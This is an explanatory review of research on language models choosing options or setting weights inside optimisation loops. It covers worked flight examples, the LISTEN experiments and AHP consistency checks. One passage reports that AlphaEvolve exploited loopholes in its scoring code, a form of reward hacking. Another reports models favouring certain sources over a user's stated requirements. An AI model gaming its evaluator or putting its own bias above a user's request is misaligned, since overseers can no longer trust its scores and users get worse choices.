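# Language models as decision-makers in optimisation loops: what fails when a model's choices replace a formal objective

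## What does a formal objective do in an optimisation loop, and how does a language model replace it?

An optimisation loop is a procedure that finds a good solution by trying many. It generates possible solutions, works out how good each one is, keeps the better ones and uses them to decide what to try next. Engineers use these loops to design batteries, delivery companies use them to match couriers with orders, and a travel website runs a very simple one when someone sorts flights by price.

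An optimisation loop usually uses a formula to decide which solution is better. In recent years researchers have built loops where a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer written requests, makes some or all of these decisions. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 152 papers from January 2023 to September 2025 that use a language model to help formulate or solve optimisation problems, most of them from the last two years of that period.

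### The loop, with six flights

Suppose a traveller wants to fly home and cares about price and duration. The traveller is the user, the person whose preferences the loop should serve. Each flight is a candidate, a possible solution that the loop may try, keep or reject.

To compare candidates the loop needs an objective function, a formula that gives every candidate a number, so that the best candidate is the one with the highest (or lowest) number. The commonest sort is a weighted sum. It multiplies each criterion by a weight, a number saying how much that criterion counts, and adds up the results. For the flights, let an hour of travel count as *w* dollars:

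score = price + *w* × hours

The lowest score wins. Here are six flights, scored with an hour worth 20 dollars and then 50.

| Flight | Price ($) | Hours | Score at *w* = 20 | Score at *w* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 9 | 300 | 570 |
| B | 180 | 5 | 280 | 430 |
| C | 240 | 3.5 | 310 | 415 |
| D | 260 | 5.5 | 370 | 535 |
| E | 330 | 3 | 390 | 480 |
| F | 400 | 2 | 440 | 500 |

With *w* at 20, the first search returns A, B and D. B has the lowest score, so the loop keeps only B. It then looks for similar flights, such as those from a nearby airport or a few hours later, and finds C, E and F. None of them scores below 280, so B stays. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or once the scores stop improving, and the traveller books B. With *w* at 50, C would have replaced B in the second round, and any third round would have looked for flights similar to C. So the formula determines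 where the loop searches as well as which flight it finally picks.

Flight D could not be chosen, because B is both cheaper and faster. The other five are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that a weighted sum always selects a Pareto-optimal candidate if all the weights are positive. Any flight that was as good on one criterion and better on the other would have a better sum. The guarantee weakens when a weight is zero. If duration had zero weight, an eleven-hour flight at 120 dollars would tie with A.

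However, weighted sums can select only some of the Pareto-optimal candidates, as *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) shows. Flight E is Pareto-optimal, but no value of *w* selects it, because E beats F only if an hour is worth less than 70 dollars and beats C only if an hour is worth more than 180. Yet E is the obvious choice for a traveller who has 350 dollars to spend and must be home in three hours.

### How wrong is a choice?

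That depends on ground-truth utility, which is how good a candidate is for the user or the task, measured independently of whatever chose it. Regret is the gap in ground-truth utility between the best available candidate and the one chosen. Suppose the traveller would actually pay 50 dollars to save an hour. Then flight C is best, costing the equivalent of 415 dollars. A loop with *w* set to 20 books B, which costs this traveller the equivalent of 430 dollars, so the regret is 15 dollars.

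A $15 gap might be large or small, so experimenters often rescale it. Ceyhan divides the gap by the difference between the best and worst Pareto-optimal candidates. In this example, that gives 15 / (570 − 415), or about 0.10, on a scale where 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is the worst.

The calculation requires knowing the true utility. In a simulation, the experimenter can invent it and hide it from the optimiser. Knowing it is much harder with real people, and Ceyhan doubts that a person's preferences always amount to one fixed function. They may be incomplete, depend on context, and change as the person learns what trade-offs are available. A traveller who discovers that a three-hour trip costs only 90 dollars more than a trip of three and a half hours may start to care about the half hour.

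### What the formula guarantees

A fixed formula has the advantage of consistency. It gives Flight B a score of 280 both today and next month, regardless of the order in which the flights are listed or how anyone words the request.

A formal objective also can't rank candidates in a circle. It gives each one a numerical score, so if B scores better than C, and C better than E, then B scores better than E. Pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two candidates, don't guarantee this. The judge could choose B over C, C over E, and then E over B. There is then no best flight among the three, and the winner depends on which pair was compared last. A loop that relies on this judge can keep swapping one candidate for another forever without making progress.

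People can also read the rule. A traveller who sees the number 20 and thinks an hour is worth more can object to the number and change it.

All of this assumes that the formula stays fixed, which it may not. Many systems first rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1, so that differences of hundreds of dollars don't outweigh differences of a few hours. On the six flights, equal weights after rescaling make an hour worth 40 dollars (a price range of 280 dollars spread over seven hours), and B and C tie for first place. Adding a 1,520-dollar business-class seat on the two-hour flight stretches the price range to 1,400 dollars, even though nobody wants that seat. The same equal weights then make an hour worth 200 dollars, and F ranks first.

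### What it doesn't guarantee

None of this makes the formula right. Price plus 20 dollars an hour never accounts for a landing at two in the morning or a connection that the traveller will probably miss.

Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models* that an objective that doesn't match the real goal, or a forgotten constraint, is hard to catch. The program can still run normally and return a solution that is optimal for the formula but poor for the actual decision.

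Even in mathematics, where goals look precise, a formal objective can fail to match the intended goal. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting programs, exploited loopholes in the scoring code. For instance, the code sometimes tested a condition only at a sample of points although it had to hold everywhere. Such loopholes are one cause of over-optimisation, in which searching harder raises the score while ground-truth utility stalls or falls.

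### Why people hand the decision over

Many preferences are easy to say but hard to formalise. A preference statement is the user's description, in ordinary language, of what they want. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that chooses from long lists on a person's behalf, quotes one from a traveller who might arrive on a Friday and wants to "fly in early enough to get a good night of sleep".

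Anybody understands that, but turning it into a formula takes an arrival time, the length of the drive from the airport, a bedtime, the number of hours that count as a good night, a penalty for each hour lost, and a way to switch the formula off on other days of the week. The traveller hasn't supplied most of these numbers and may not know them. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty: people can often comment usefully on a result in front of them without being able to write down the function behind their comments. A single comment, such as "Nothing over 350 dollars", can also settle every comparison between a flight under the limit and one over it.

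Asking the user for weights is of limited help. Ceyhan observes that even people who are willing to give weights find them hard to interpret, because their effect depends on units and scales. For example, a weight of 20 per hour is equivalent to a weight of one third per minute. The traditional answer is to hire a specialist to write the formula. According to Wasserkrug and colleagues, this takes rare expertise and several rounds of discussion between a modeller who thinks in mathematics and a manager who thinks about the business.

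The user could compare the options by hand, without a formula. With 300 flights, keeping the better of two each time takes 299 comparisons, or about two and a half hours at half a minute each. Comparing every possible pair takes 44,850. Removing flights that aren't Pareto-optimal shortens the list considerably when there are two criteria but may barely help when there are ten, because each extra criterion gives a flight another way to avoid being ruled out.

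The difficulty of writing formulas is a good reason to let a model work directly from the preference statement. But that difficulty doesn't mean the model will fill the gaps as the user would have. When a model chooses a flight, it in effect picks the numbers missing from the request for a good night's sleep, and the user may never see them.

### Proposing and deciding

Many optimisation systems, including AlphaEvolve in its basic form, use a language model without letting it decide anything. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the model suggests changes to a program, and evaluation code written by the user runs the new program and returns its scores. If the task is to find the largest graph (a network of points and links) with some property, the evaluation code builds the graph, checks the property and returns the size. Programs that score well go into a database, from which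 the system draws examples for the model's next prompt.

In this arrangement, a bad suggestion wastes one evaluation. The proposer still influences the outcome, since only proposed candidates get scored, but it can't promote its own bad ideas. The limitation is that the method suits a narrower range of problems. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside their scope, and sleep quality would be similarly hard to score automatically.

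When the model decides which candidates to keep, its errors affect later rounds. A good candidate that it rejects is lost, and the next round builds on the ones it kept.

### Four ways to take over the decision

The smallest change is to let the model set the weights and keep the formula. The traveller writes "I'm tired and I don't mind paying a bit more", the model turns this into *w* = 50, and the formula scores the flights as before. One of LISTEN's two methods works this way. The program finds the winner under the model's first weights, shows the model that winner with its real price and other details, and asks for better weights. ParetoChat gives the model a wider choice of formulas. The model can put the criteria in strict order of priority, name a target to get close to, or set limits on a criterion, and a conventional solver then finds the solution. Within a round, the ranking still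 has no cycles and the weights can still be read. But because a model now chooses *w*, the same sentence may produce a different *w* another time.

A model can also choose the best candidate directly, without a formula. LISTEN's other method shows the model small batches of candidates, asks it to pick the best in each, and then has it choose among the batch winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in Google's Co-Scientist, where a language model judges competing hypotheses in a tournament and feedback from the tournament shapes the next hypotheses.

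A language model can weigh factors that aren't in the data, such as an airline's reputation or the elegance of an idea, but its choices have none of the formula's guarantees. Co-Scientist gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. These ratings always produce an orderly list, even if the comparisons behind them are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

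Some trials, such as a crash simulation or a week of laboratory work, take too many resources to run on every candidate. The standard tool here is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. The statistical model is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the trial, predicting a candidate's result with fewer resources.

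*LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) compares methods that ask language models quite different questions. One asks the model what value a design will achieve, and another asks which region of the search space looks promising. The paper's own method asks only which of two designs needs the larger upward correction to its low-fidelity simulation result, and it uses accurate simulations to decide how far to trust the answer. *LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces some experiments with the model's predictions and reserves real ones for regions where uncertainty is high.

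In most of these designs, the language model advises and a fixed rule chooses the trial. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing a trial from committing to it and gives the commitment to the language model, which may accept, adjust or override the statistical proposal. The loop still judges each candidate it tries by the measured result, but it has no measurements for the candidates that the model passed over.

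Finally, a language model can grade candidates while a program selects among them. A model used this way is a model judge. AlphaEvolve offers this option for qualities that are hard to evaluate in code, such as a program's simplicity. It either uses the grade alongside the other scores or discards candidates based on it.

LILO's grades take the form of pairwise comparisons. The model reads the user's comments and labels which of two results the user would prefer, and a statistical model then looks for a utility function *g* that fits the labels. It assumes that the probability of a label favouring result *y* over result *y′* is

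Φ( (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y′*)) / (√2 *λ*) )

where *λ* is the amount of noise in the labels and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability. Two equally good results give a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the closer the probability gets to certainty. Labels that contradict each other count as noise, so the fitted utility has no cycles even if the labels do. That repairs inconsistency. If the model misreads the user in the same way every time, the labels will agree with one another beautifully and *g* will reproduce the misreading.

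## How well does a model pick from a long list of options on a person's behalf?

LISTEN is the most direct test of how well a model picks on a person's behalf. Jovine and colleagues asked people with experience of each task to describe in writing which flight, headphones or exam timetable they wanted, and then to rank their favourites from a list. The model received the description but not the ranking. Its choices usually matched the person's ranking more closely than simple alternatives did, such as averaging all the numbers. But its success depended heavily on whether it chose items directly or wrote weights for a formula. With the longest list, the direct method never showed the model most of the options.

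### What the model reads

Each prompt has five parts. The first is a persona for the model, such as "You are a University registrar". Definitions of the attributes come next (a conflict, for example, is a student with two exams at the same time), followed by the user's preference statement, the item or items under consideration, and instructions for formatting the answer. The model has no record of the user's past choices, so the preference statement is its only information about that user.

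### Writing weights or picking winners

In LISTEN-U (for "utility"), the model gives each numerical attribute a weight, and the program rescales the attributes to run from 0 to 1 before it scores the list. The model then reviews the winner, including details that the scoring formula can't use, such as a product description, and revises the weights.

Suppose the model starts by giving a low price a weight of 0.6 and a short trip a weight of 0.4. For the six flights in the earlier example, that makes an hour worth about 27 dollars, and flight B wins. The model then treats B's five hours as too long for someone who wrote that they were tired, and swaps the weights. An hour is now worth 60 dollars, so C wins.

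LISTEN-U scores every item in every round, however long the list is, but shows the model only one per round. After the final revision, the program returns the new winner without showing it to the model, so nothing in the loop catches the mistake if that revision goes too far. The model's influence is also indirect. It can't mark down a particular headphone brand, for example, and can only change the weight of something else, such as price or rating, which may not bring a different item to the top.

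In LISTEN-T (for "tournament"), the model picks winners from small, randomly drawn batches, without a formula. In the main experiments the model had 25 calls and batches of 32, so it chose 24 batch winners and used the last call to pick among them. With this method, the model can apply a budget limit or react to a product description directly. The method still implicitly assumes that a single consistent ranking lies behind the model's choices, as Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

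### The lists and the scoring

The four lists differ greatly in length. The exam timetables came from an optimiser that produced 4,938 Pareto-optimal schedules for a university. The flights came from a commercial search engine and the headphones from Amazon.

| Task | Items | Items the expert ranked | Chance that a random item is on the expert's list | Concordance (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
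| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.056 | 0.336 |

For each task, one person wrote the preference statement and ranked the items, and that ranking stands in for ground-truth utility. The result for each list therefore shows how well the model served a single person. Another method might have performed best for a traveller with a different preference statement.

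Nobody can carefully rank 4,938 timetables, so the experts ranked only the handful they considered most relevant. Jovine and colleagues score each choice by its normalised average rank, where lower is better. An item the expert ranked scores its rank divided by the total number of items. Every unranked item scores the average of the remaining ranks, divided by the same total. For the timetables, the expert's first choice scores 0.0002, the eleventh and last scores 0.002, and each of the other 4,927 scores 0.501.

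On long lists, the measure is close to half the fraction of runs that picked a timetable outside the expert's list. A score of 0.25 means that about half the runs picked one on the list, and picking at random scores about 0.5 on average. A timetable that the expert would have placed twelfth counts as badly as the worst one, and some of the misses may be good timetables that the expert didn't rank.

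Each method ran 40 times with each of two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither was among the strongest models even in 2025. The four baselines were: a random pick, an equal-weighted average of the numerical attributes, a single request for the model to rank the entire list, and human volunteers who read the same preference statement.

### Which method did better

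On the flights from Ithaca to Reston, LISTEN-U did best and LISTEN-T came second. On the flights from Chicago to New York, LISTEN-T did best, while LISTEN-U repeatedly chose flights that weren't on the traveller's list. LISTEN-U was only slightly better than the equal-weighted average with Llama, and no better with Gemini. The extended version of the paper includes another one-way flight task with the same pattern. LISTEN-T improved by the end of its 25 calls, while the other methods stayed around 0.5, the score of a random pick.

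The Chicago traveller's statement helps explain the failure. The traveller strongly prefers to leave after 3:30 p.m. on Friday but wants the earliest possible flight on Saturday. A single weight on departure time has to favour either late flights or early ones, so even a model that interprets the request correctly cannot express it in the weights. LISTEN-T avoids the problem because the model reads the flights themselves and can apply a different rule to each day.

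Both methods generally beat a single request to rank the whole list. Some lists were too long for the model to read at once. The equal-weighted average was weaker overall, but with Gemini it slightly beat LISTEN-U on one task, even though it ignores the preference statement.

Jovine and colleagues conclude that LISTEN-U excels when a weighted sum suits the person's preferences and that LISTEN-T is more robust. But in the Gemini runs, LISTEN-U beat LISTEN-T on the exam timetables, which have the lowest concordance of the four lists and are therefore where weighted sums should work worst.

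### Measuring whether a weighted sum can work

Concordance estimates how easily a weighted sum can rank one of the expert's favourites first. The calculation generates 10,000 random weighted sums, drawing each weight independently between −1 and 1, and counts how many put an item from the expert's list first. Only 15 in 10,000 did for the exam timetables, compared with about a third for the Ithaca flights.

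To test the measure, the researchers removed the strict budget and required features from the statement in the headphones task. Concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244, and LISTEN-U improved significantly, as the measure predicted. LISTEN-T did about equally well on both versions. The difference makes sense because LISTEN-U uses a weighted sum, which has trouble with a rule like "at most 200 dollars". It treats 199 and 201 dollars as almost the same, and it lets a long battery life make up for a price over the limit.

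The experiment probably changed more than the wording of the statement. The concordance calculation uses the items and the expert's list of favourites, not the wording, so if concordance rose, the list presumably changed too. LISTEN-U then had a different target as well as different instructions. The experiment is also a single comparison on the shortest of the four lists.

A low concordance doesn't prove that no good weights exist, either. Random weights include absurd ones that reward extra conflicts or higher prices. The exam prompt defines 11 attributes, and lower is better on all of them. Only one random formula in 2,048 has all 11 directions right, but a model that has read the definitions gets them right immediately. A concordance of 0.0015 could therefore come from a task where sensible weights work quite well. That would fit LISTEN-U's success on the timetables, although some good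 candidates, like flight E in the earlier example, can't rank first under any weights.

The length of the expert's list matters too. A random pick lands on the headphones list almost 20% of the time, because the expert ranked 15 of only 77 items, while random formulas landed on it 5.5% of the time. By this comparison, weighted sums suit the headphones task much less well than its concordance suggests. Random formulas also did about seven times worse than random picks on the Chicago flights. They did about as well as random picks on the timetables, and better only on the Ithaca flights.

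Calculating concordance requires the expert's ranking, which a new user hasn't provided. Someone deciding between the two methods would instead have to look for warning signs in the preference statement, such as hard limits or rules that apply only on certain days.

### What sampling costs

LISTEN-T has a limitation that has nothing to do with the model's judgement. It can't choose an item that it never draws. Each batch is a fresh random sample from the full list, so the chance that a particular item appears in at least one of 24 batches of 32 is

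1 − (1 − 32/*N*)²⁴

where *N* is the number of items. For the exam timetables, this gives the expert's first choice only about a 14% chance of ever being in front of the model. The chance of drawing at least one of the 11 ranked timetables is about 82%.

| Task | Chance of showing the expert's first choice | Chance of showing any ranked item | Calls needed to show every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 14% | 82% | 161 |
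| Flights, Chicago to New York | 58% | over 99.9% | 30 |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 98% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| Headphones | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 |

Even a flawless judge would miss the exam list in 18% of runs, giving an average score of about 0.09. On the Chicago flights, it would miss the traveller's favourite 42% of the time but still score almost 0, because it would nearly always find another flight high on the list. Any sizeable error by LISTEN-T on the flight task must therefore come from the model's choices.

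The last column shows how many calls a different sampling rule would need to solve most of this problem. The program would split the list into batches that don't overlap, then run further rounds among the winners. For the Chicago flights, 29 batches and a final would show the model every flight in 30 calls, five more than LISTEN-T used. The timetables would take 155 batches, five more for the winners and a final, for a total of 161 calls. That is more than six times the budget, but the extra calls might be worthwhile for a timetable that affects thousands of students.

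By the same arithmetic, a flawless judge should do much better with larger batches. With batches of two and 25 calls, the chance of drawing any of the 11 ranked timetables falls from 82% to about 10%. Yet Jovine and colleagues were surprised to find that performance hardly changed across batch sizes from 2 to 32. One possible explanation is that larger batches contain more good items but make the model worse at finding them.

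*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) provides some independent evidence for this. It tested models on tasks with a known correct answer and found that accuracy fell as the number of options grew. The decline appeared across several model families and continued up to 640 options, including with a strong closed model. The paper also tested step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and pairwise comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Some of these raised accuracy, but none stopped the decline. So a newer model that can read all 903 flights at once won't necessarily choose well among them.

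Covering the whole list in small batches isn't always better, though. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) used this kind of tournament to choose which material to test next from a fixed pool. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the tournament was sometimes one of the best methods and sometimes worse than choosing at random. Small batches worked better on some tasks, and a wider view of the pool helped on others. Showing the model the whole pool at once tended to give more variable results, even when the average number of rounds needed to find the best material was similar. So the steady results across batch sizes in LISTEN may be particular to its four tasks.

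### How much does the preference statement contribute?

A model that picks a good flight may be following the traveller's own preferences or relying on what most travellers like. To test which, Jovine and colleagues removed the preference statement, leaving only the persona and the attribute definitions.

The statement never made results worse, but how much it helped depended on the task, the method and the model. On the flight tasks with Llama, it helped LISTEN-T significantly but LISTEN-U only marginally, and the trends with Gemini were similar. On the exam timetables, LISTEN-U did about as well without the statement when using Llama, but worse when using Gemini.

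The content of the statements may explain some of the variation. The exam definitions already specify that lower numbers are better and that the model must minimise conflicts, which may be why LISTEN-U managed without the statement when it used Llama. The headphones shopper in the extended version has more unusual tastes. This student likes heavier headphones because light ones feel poorly made, and doesn't care about price. A model can't infer these preferences from a list of attributes, and without the statement LISTEN-U did by far the worst of the methods on that task.

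In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) examined a similar question with many more people. Their system prompts a language model to estimate a user's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs the person would pay to save an hour of travel. It turns these estimates into starting weights for a statistical model of choice, which then updates them from the user's real decisions. The researchers tested the system on seven datasets covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users from each.

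Before the system had seen any decisions, the model's estimates raised the accuracy of the system's predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points over a starting point that assumed nothing about preferences. But on most of the datasets, describing the task alone helped almost as much as describing both the task and the user. The model was mainly contributing its knowledge of what people in general want. That helps typical users, so a good average score can hide poor results for people with unusual preferences.

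The same experiments give some evidence against LISTEN-T's apparent robustness. Arcanjo and colleagues also had the language model predict choices directly, with the user's past choices in the prompt. Direct prediction was never significantly more accurate than estimating weights and updating them, and it was up to 18 points less accurate. But their users chose among a few options with a few attributes each, and weighted sums suit such choices much better than they suit the Chicago traveller's rules about Fridays and Saturdays.

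### Preferences the user never expressed

A model's choices can also reflect preferences that the person doesn't have. The Chicago traveller had no preference among airlines, but the model still saw the airline's name when it chose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied such preferences in 12 models that searched for items such as products, hotels and research papers on a user's behalf. Each model favoured some sources (the sites or services that the items came from).

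The model's preference for certain sources could outweigh the request itself. The researchers looked at cases where one item met one fewer requirement than another. The model chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time when that item came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source. When the sources were reversed, it almost never chose the worse item. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and relabelling an item with a favoured source made the model choose it more often.

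The preference seems to arise partly because the model fills in missing information with assumptions about the source. Song and colleagues reduced it by supplying the missing details or by adding a prompt that countered the assumptions. LISTEN-U offers some protection when its formula excludes the brand or seller, because the model then can't reward the name directly. LISTEN-T offers none unless someone removes the name from the list.

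### Can anyone choose well from a written description?

The human volunteers in the LISTEN experiments had the preference statement, the attribute definitions and a tool for filtering and sorting the items. Each ranked the 20 items that seemed to fit best, and the comparison used only their first choice. The best of these choices were very close to the expert's favourite, but many others weren't on the expert's list. The model's choices were on the list more consistently, though Jovine and colleagues suspect that it was worse at the finest trade-offs.

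The average of only four volunteers is weak evidence of how people compare with models, but their disagreement is more informative. If careful readers of the same statement choose quite different items, the statement may not contain enough information to identify the expert's favourites, so a model that misses them hasn't necessarily misread it.

The statements were also unusually thorough. The experts wrote them as detailed instructions to an assistant, and the exam statement lists the attributes in order across three tiers of priority. Someone booking a flight on a phone is unlikely to write anything so complete.

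*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measured how much of their preferences ordinary people convey to an AI agent. In the experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They had a financial incentive to write good instructions. Each person then made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with those made on their behalf by Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the experiment began in early 2026.

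The model matched 71% of the new choices when given the written instructions and 74% when given the 13 earlier choices instead. With only two of those earlier choices, it did as well as with the written instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Choosing at random between the two lotteries in each pair would match about half the choices. The model still missed more than a quarter of them in both cases, on a much easier task than finding one flight among 903.

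Written instructions did worse largely because people struggled to put the necessary information into them. When the researchers had an AI write the instructions, the agent that followed them did about as well as the one that had seen the person's choices. Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for about half of the participants and written instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. When Ellis and Huang let participants decide which of the two agents would act for them, participants picked the more accurate one no more often than they would have by chance.

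## What can go wrong when the model sets the weights?

A model can identify exactly what someone wants and still choose badly if it has to express those preferences as weights. Some preferences don't fit into a weighted sum, and the effect of a weight depends on a scale that the model may never be given. The model can also be wrong about what the person cares about. That error is the hardest to catch, because the standard mathematical check on weights only tests whether they are consistent with one another.

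### Preferences that no weights can express

Suppose someone is choosing between three apartments, each scored from 0 to 1 for quietness and for location. The first scores (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.45, 0.45). Many people would take the third, because each of the others scores 0 on one criterion.

No weighted sum will select the third apartment, which scores 0.45 on both quietness and location, just as none selected flight E in the earlier example. If quietness has weight *w* and location has weight 1 − *w*, the three apartments score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme apartments always wins. A model asked for weights could therefore describe the person's wish for a compromise perfectly in words, but no weights it gave would select the compromise apartment. If that apartment scored 0.51 on both criteria instead, equal weights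 would select it.

The problem goes away when the user can blend candidates. A health programme with 400 phone calls to make can follow one plan for half of them and another for the rest. Blending plans worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives about (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both criteria, so the compromise is unnecessary. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2026) relies on a theorem that each Pareto-optimal plan can be reached with some set of weights. The theorem requires convexity, which means that plans can be blended in this way. It fails for a list of separate items, such as apartments, that can't be blended.

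Hard limits cause similar trouble, as they did in the headphones task, and raising the weight on price doesn't help much. If a traveller has only 350 dollars, a weight high enough to rule out every flight above that limit may also rank a very slow flight at 250 dollars above a good one at 340.

Strict tiers of priority need extreme weights. Suppose a university wants as few exam conflicts as possible and considers back-to-back exams only to break ties. If the timetables differ by up to 2,000 back-to-back exams, a conflict has to weigh more than 2,000 times as much as a back-to-back exam. Adding a third tier whose counts differ by up to 500 raises the top weight to more than a million times the lowest. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the tiers in the right order, but when applied to raw counts, avoiding three back-to-back exams outweighs one extra conflict.

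In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot answer that names the wrong capital of France can outscore the right one under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing line. When each criterion is scored yes or no, a correct answer is certain to outscore an incorrect one only if correctness has more weight than all the other criteria combined. Overlapping criteria cause a related error. If three criteria describe the same recommendation in different words, an answer that makes the recommendation gets credit three times.

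The simplest way to enforce a hard limit is to remove every candidate that breaks it and apply the weights to the rest. Xiong and Tambe prefer to treat a preference as a second objective, partly because strict limits can conflict and leave no solution. That is a good argument for a request like "reach more rural patients", where falling slightly short is better than having no plan, but a poor one for the traveller with 350 dollars, who would rather hear that no flight is affordable.

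### The same weights on a different list

Here are four new flights, with price and duration each rescaled so that 0 is the best value on the list and 1 is the worst. The two criteria have equal weights, and the flight with the lowest score wins.

| Flight | Price ($) | Hours | Score without S | Score with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Q | 300 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| R | 400 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
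| S | 1,000 | 4 | not listed | 0.500 |

Q wins without flight S, but adding S makes R win, even though S is as slow as R and costs 600 dollars more. Like the business-class seat in the earlier example, S widens the price range, so the same weights now make an hour worth 200 dollars instead of 50. R is an hour faster than Q and costs 100 dollars more, so it beats Q only when an hour is worth more than 100 dollars.

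To keep an hour worth 50 dollars after S appears, the model would have to change its weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 for price and 0.2 for duration. A model that sets its weights without seeing the range lacks the information to make this change. LISTEN-U gives the model some chance to detect the problem, because it shows the model the winner after each round. A program can avoid the problem by fixing the range in advance or by asking the model for an exchange rate, such as dollars per hour, though the model's exchange rates may also be inconsistent.

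The choice of units matters in the same way. In *LAPPI* (2025), Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues built a trip planner in which GPT-4 gives each sight a score from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution under a formula, then plans the route. The formula adds up the scores and subtracts 0.1 points for each hour of the trip, which is just enough to break ties between similar routes. If someone entered the times in minutes without changing the weight, the formula would subtract 6 points for each hour, and the solver would skip a sight worth 5 points if visiting it added an hour to the trip.

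Even shifting every score by the same amount can change the plan. Suppose a museum scores 9, and two squares that together take as long to visit score 5 each. The solver picks the squares, because their total is 10. If the model had scored every sight two points lower, the solver would pick the museum, by 7 to 6, although the differences between the sights' scores would be the same. Telling the model to score from 0 to 10 doesn't determine which set of scores it will produce.

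### Getting weights from comparisons

People and models both have trouble naming several weights at once. The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, splits the task into comparisons between two criteria at a time. The decision-maker rates how many times more important one criterion is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and the method calculates the weights from these ratings.

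Suppose a model rates price as 3 times as important as duration, duration as 3 times as important as comfort, and price as 5 times as important as comfort. These ratings go into a matrix in which each entry compares the row's criterion with the column's. The entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

| | Price | Duration | Comfort | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
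| Price | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.637 |
| Duration | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.258 |
| Comfort | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.105 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector. This is the set of weights that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. For price, the multiplication gives

1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 ≈ 1.94

which is about 3.039 times the original 0.637. The other two rows give the same multiple. With three criteria there is a shortcut: multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide by the total of the three results.

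The multiple, written *λ*, also measures how well the answers fit together. If price is 3 times as important as duration and duration is 3 times as important as comfort, price should be 9 times as important as comfort, but the model's answer was 5. When the answers fit perfectly, *λ* equals the number of criteria, *n*. Any mismatch makes it larger. The consistency index is

(*λ* − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = (3.039 − 3) / 2 ≈ 0.019

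Dividing the consistency index by the average index of random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.033. By convention, a ratio up to 0.1 is acceptable, which means the answers are at most a tenth as inconsistent as random ones.

A matrix can fail this test even if the answers agree on the order of the criteria. If the model had answered 3 to all three questions, price would still come first and comfort last, but the ratio would be 0.117.

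### How often do models pass?

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, on 20 decision goals from areas such as electronics, travel, education, health and finance. For each goal, the model listed main criteria, divided each one into smaller criteria and compared the criteria within each group. Of the 117 resulting matrices, 67 (57.3%) had a consistency ratio of 0.1 or less. The average ratio was 0.105 and the worst was 0.404.

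The model's comparisons may be slightly less consistent than these results suggest, because the CritLens instructions allowed groups of two criteria. A matrix with two criteria contains only one comparison, so it can't be inconsistent, and any matrix of that size passed automatically.

The pass rate also depends on the task. In *Doc2AHP*, the same researchers (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 about 20 expert documents on choosing a family hotel. When the model worked alone, about 89% of its matrices passed. The rate was 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta, and 87% for the larger 70B version. These figures come from five runs of a single scenario, so the 20 goals in CritLens give a broader picture.

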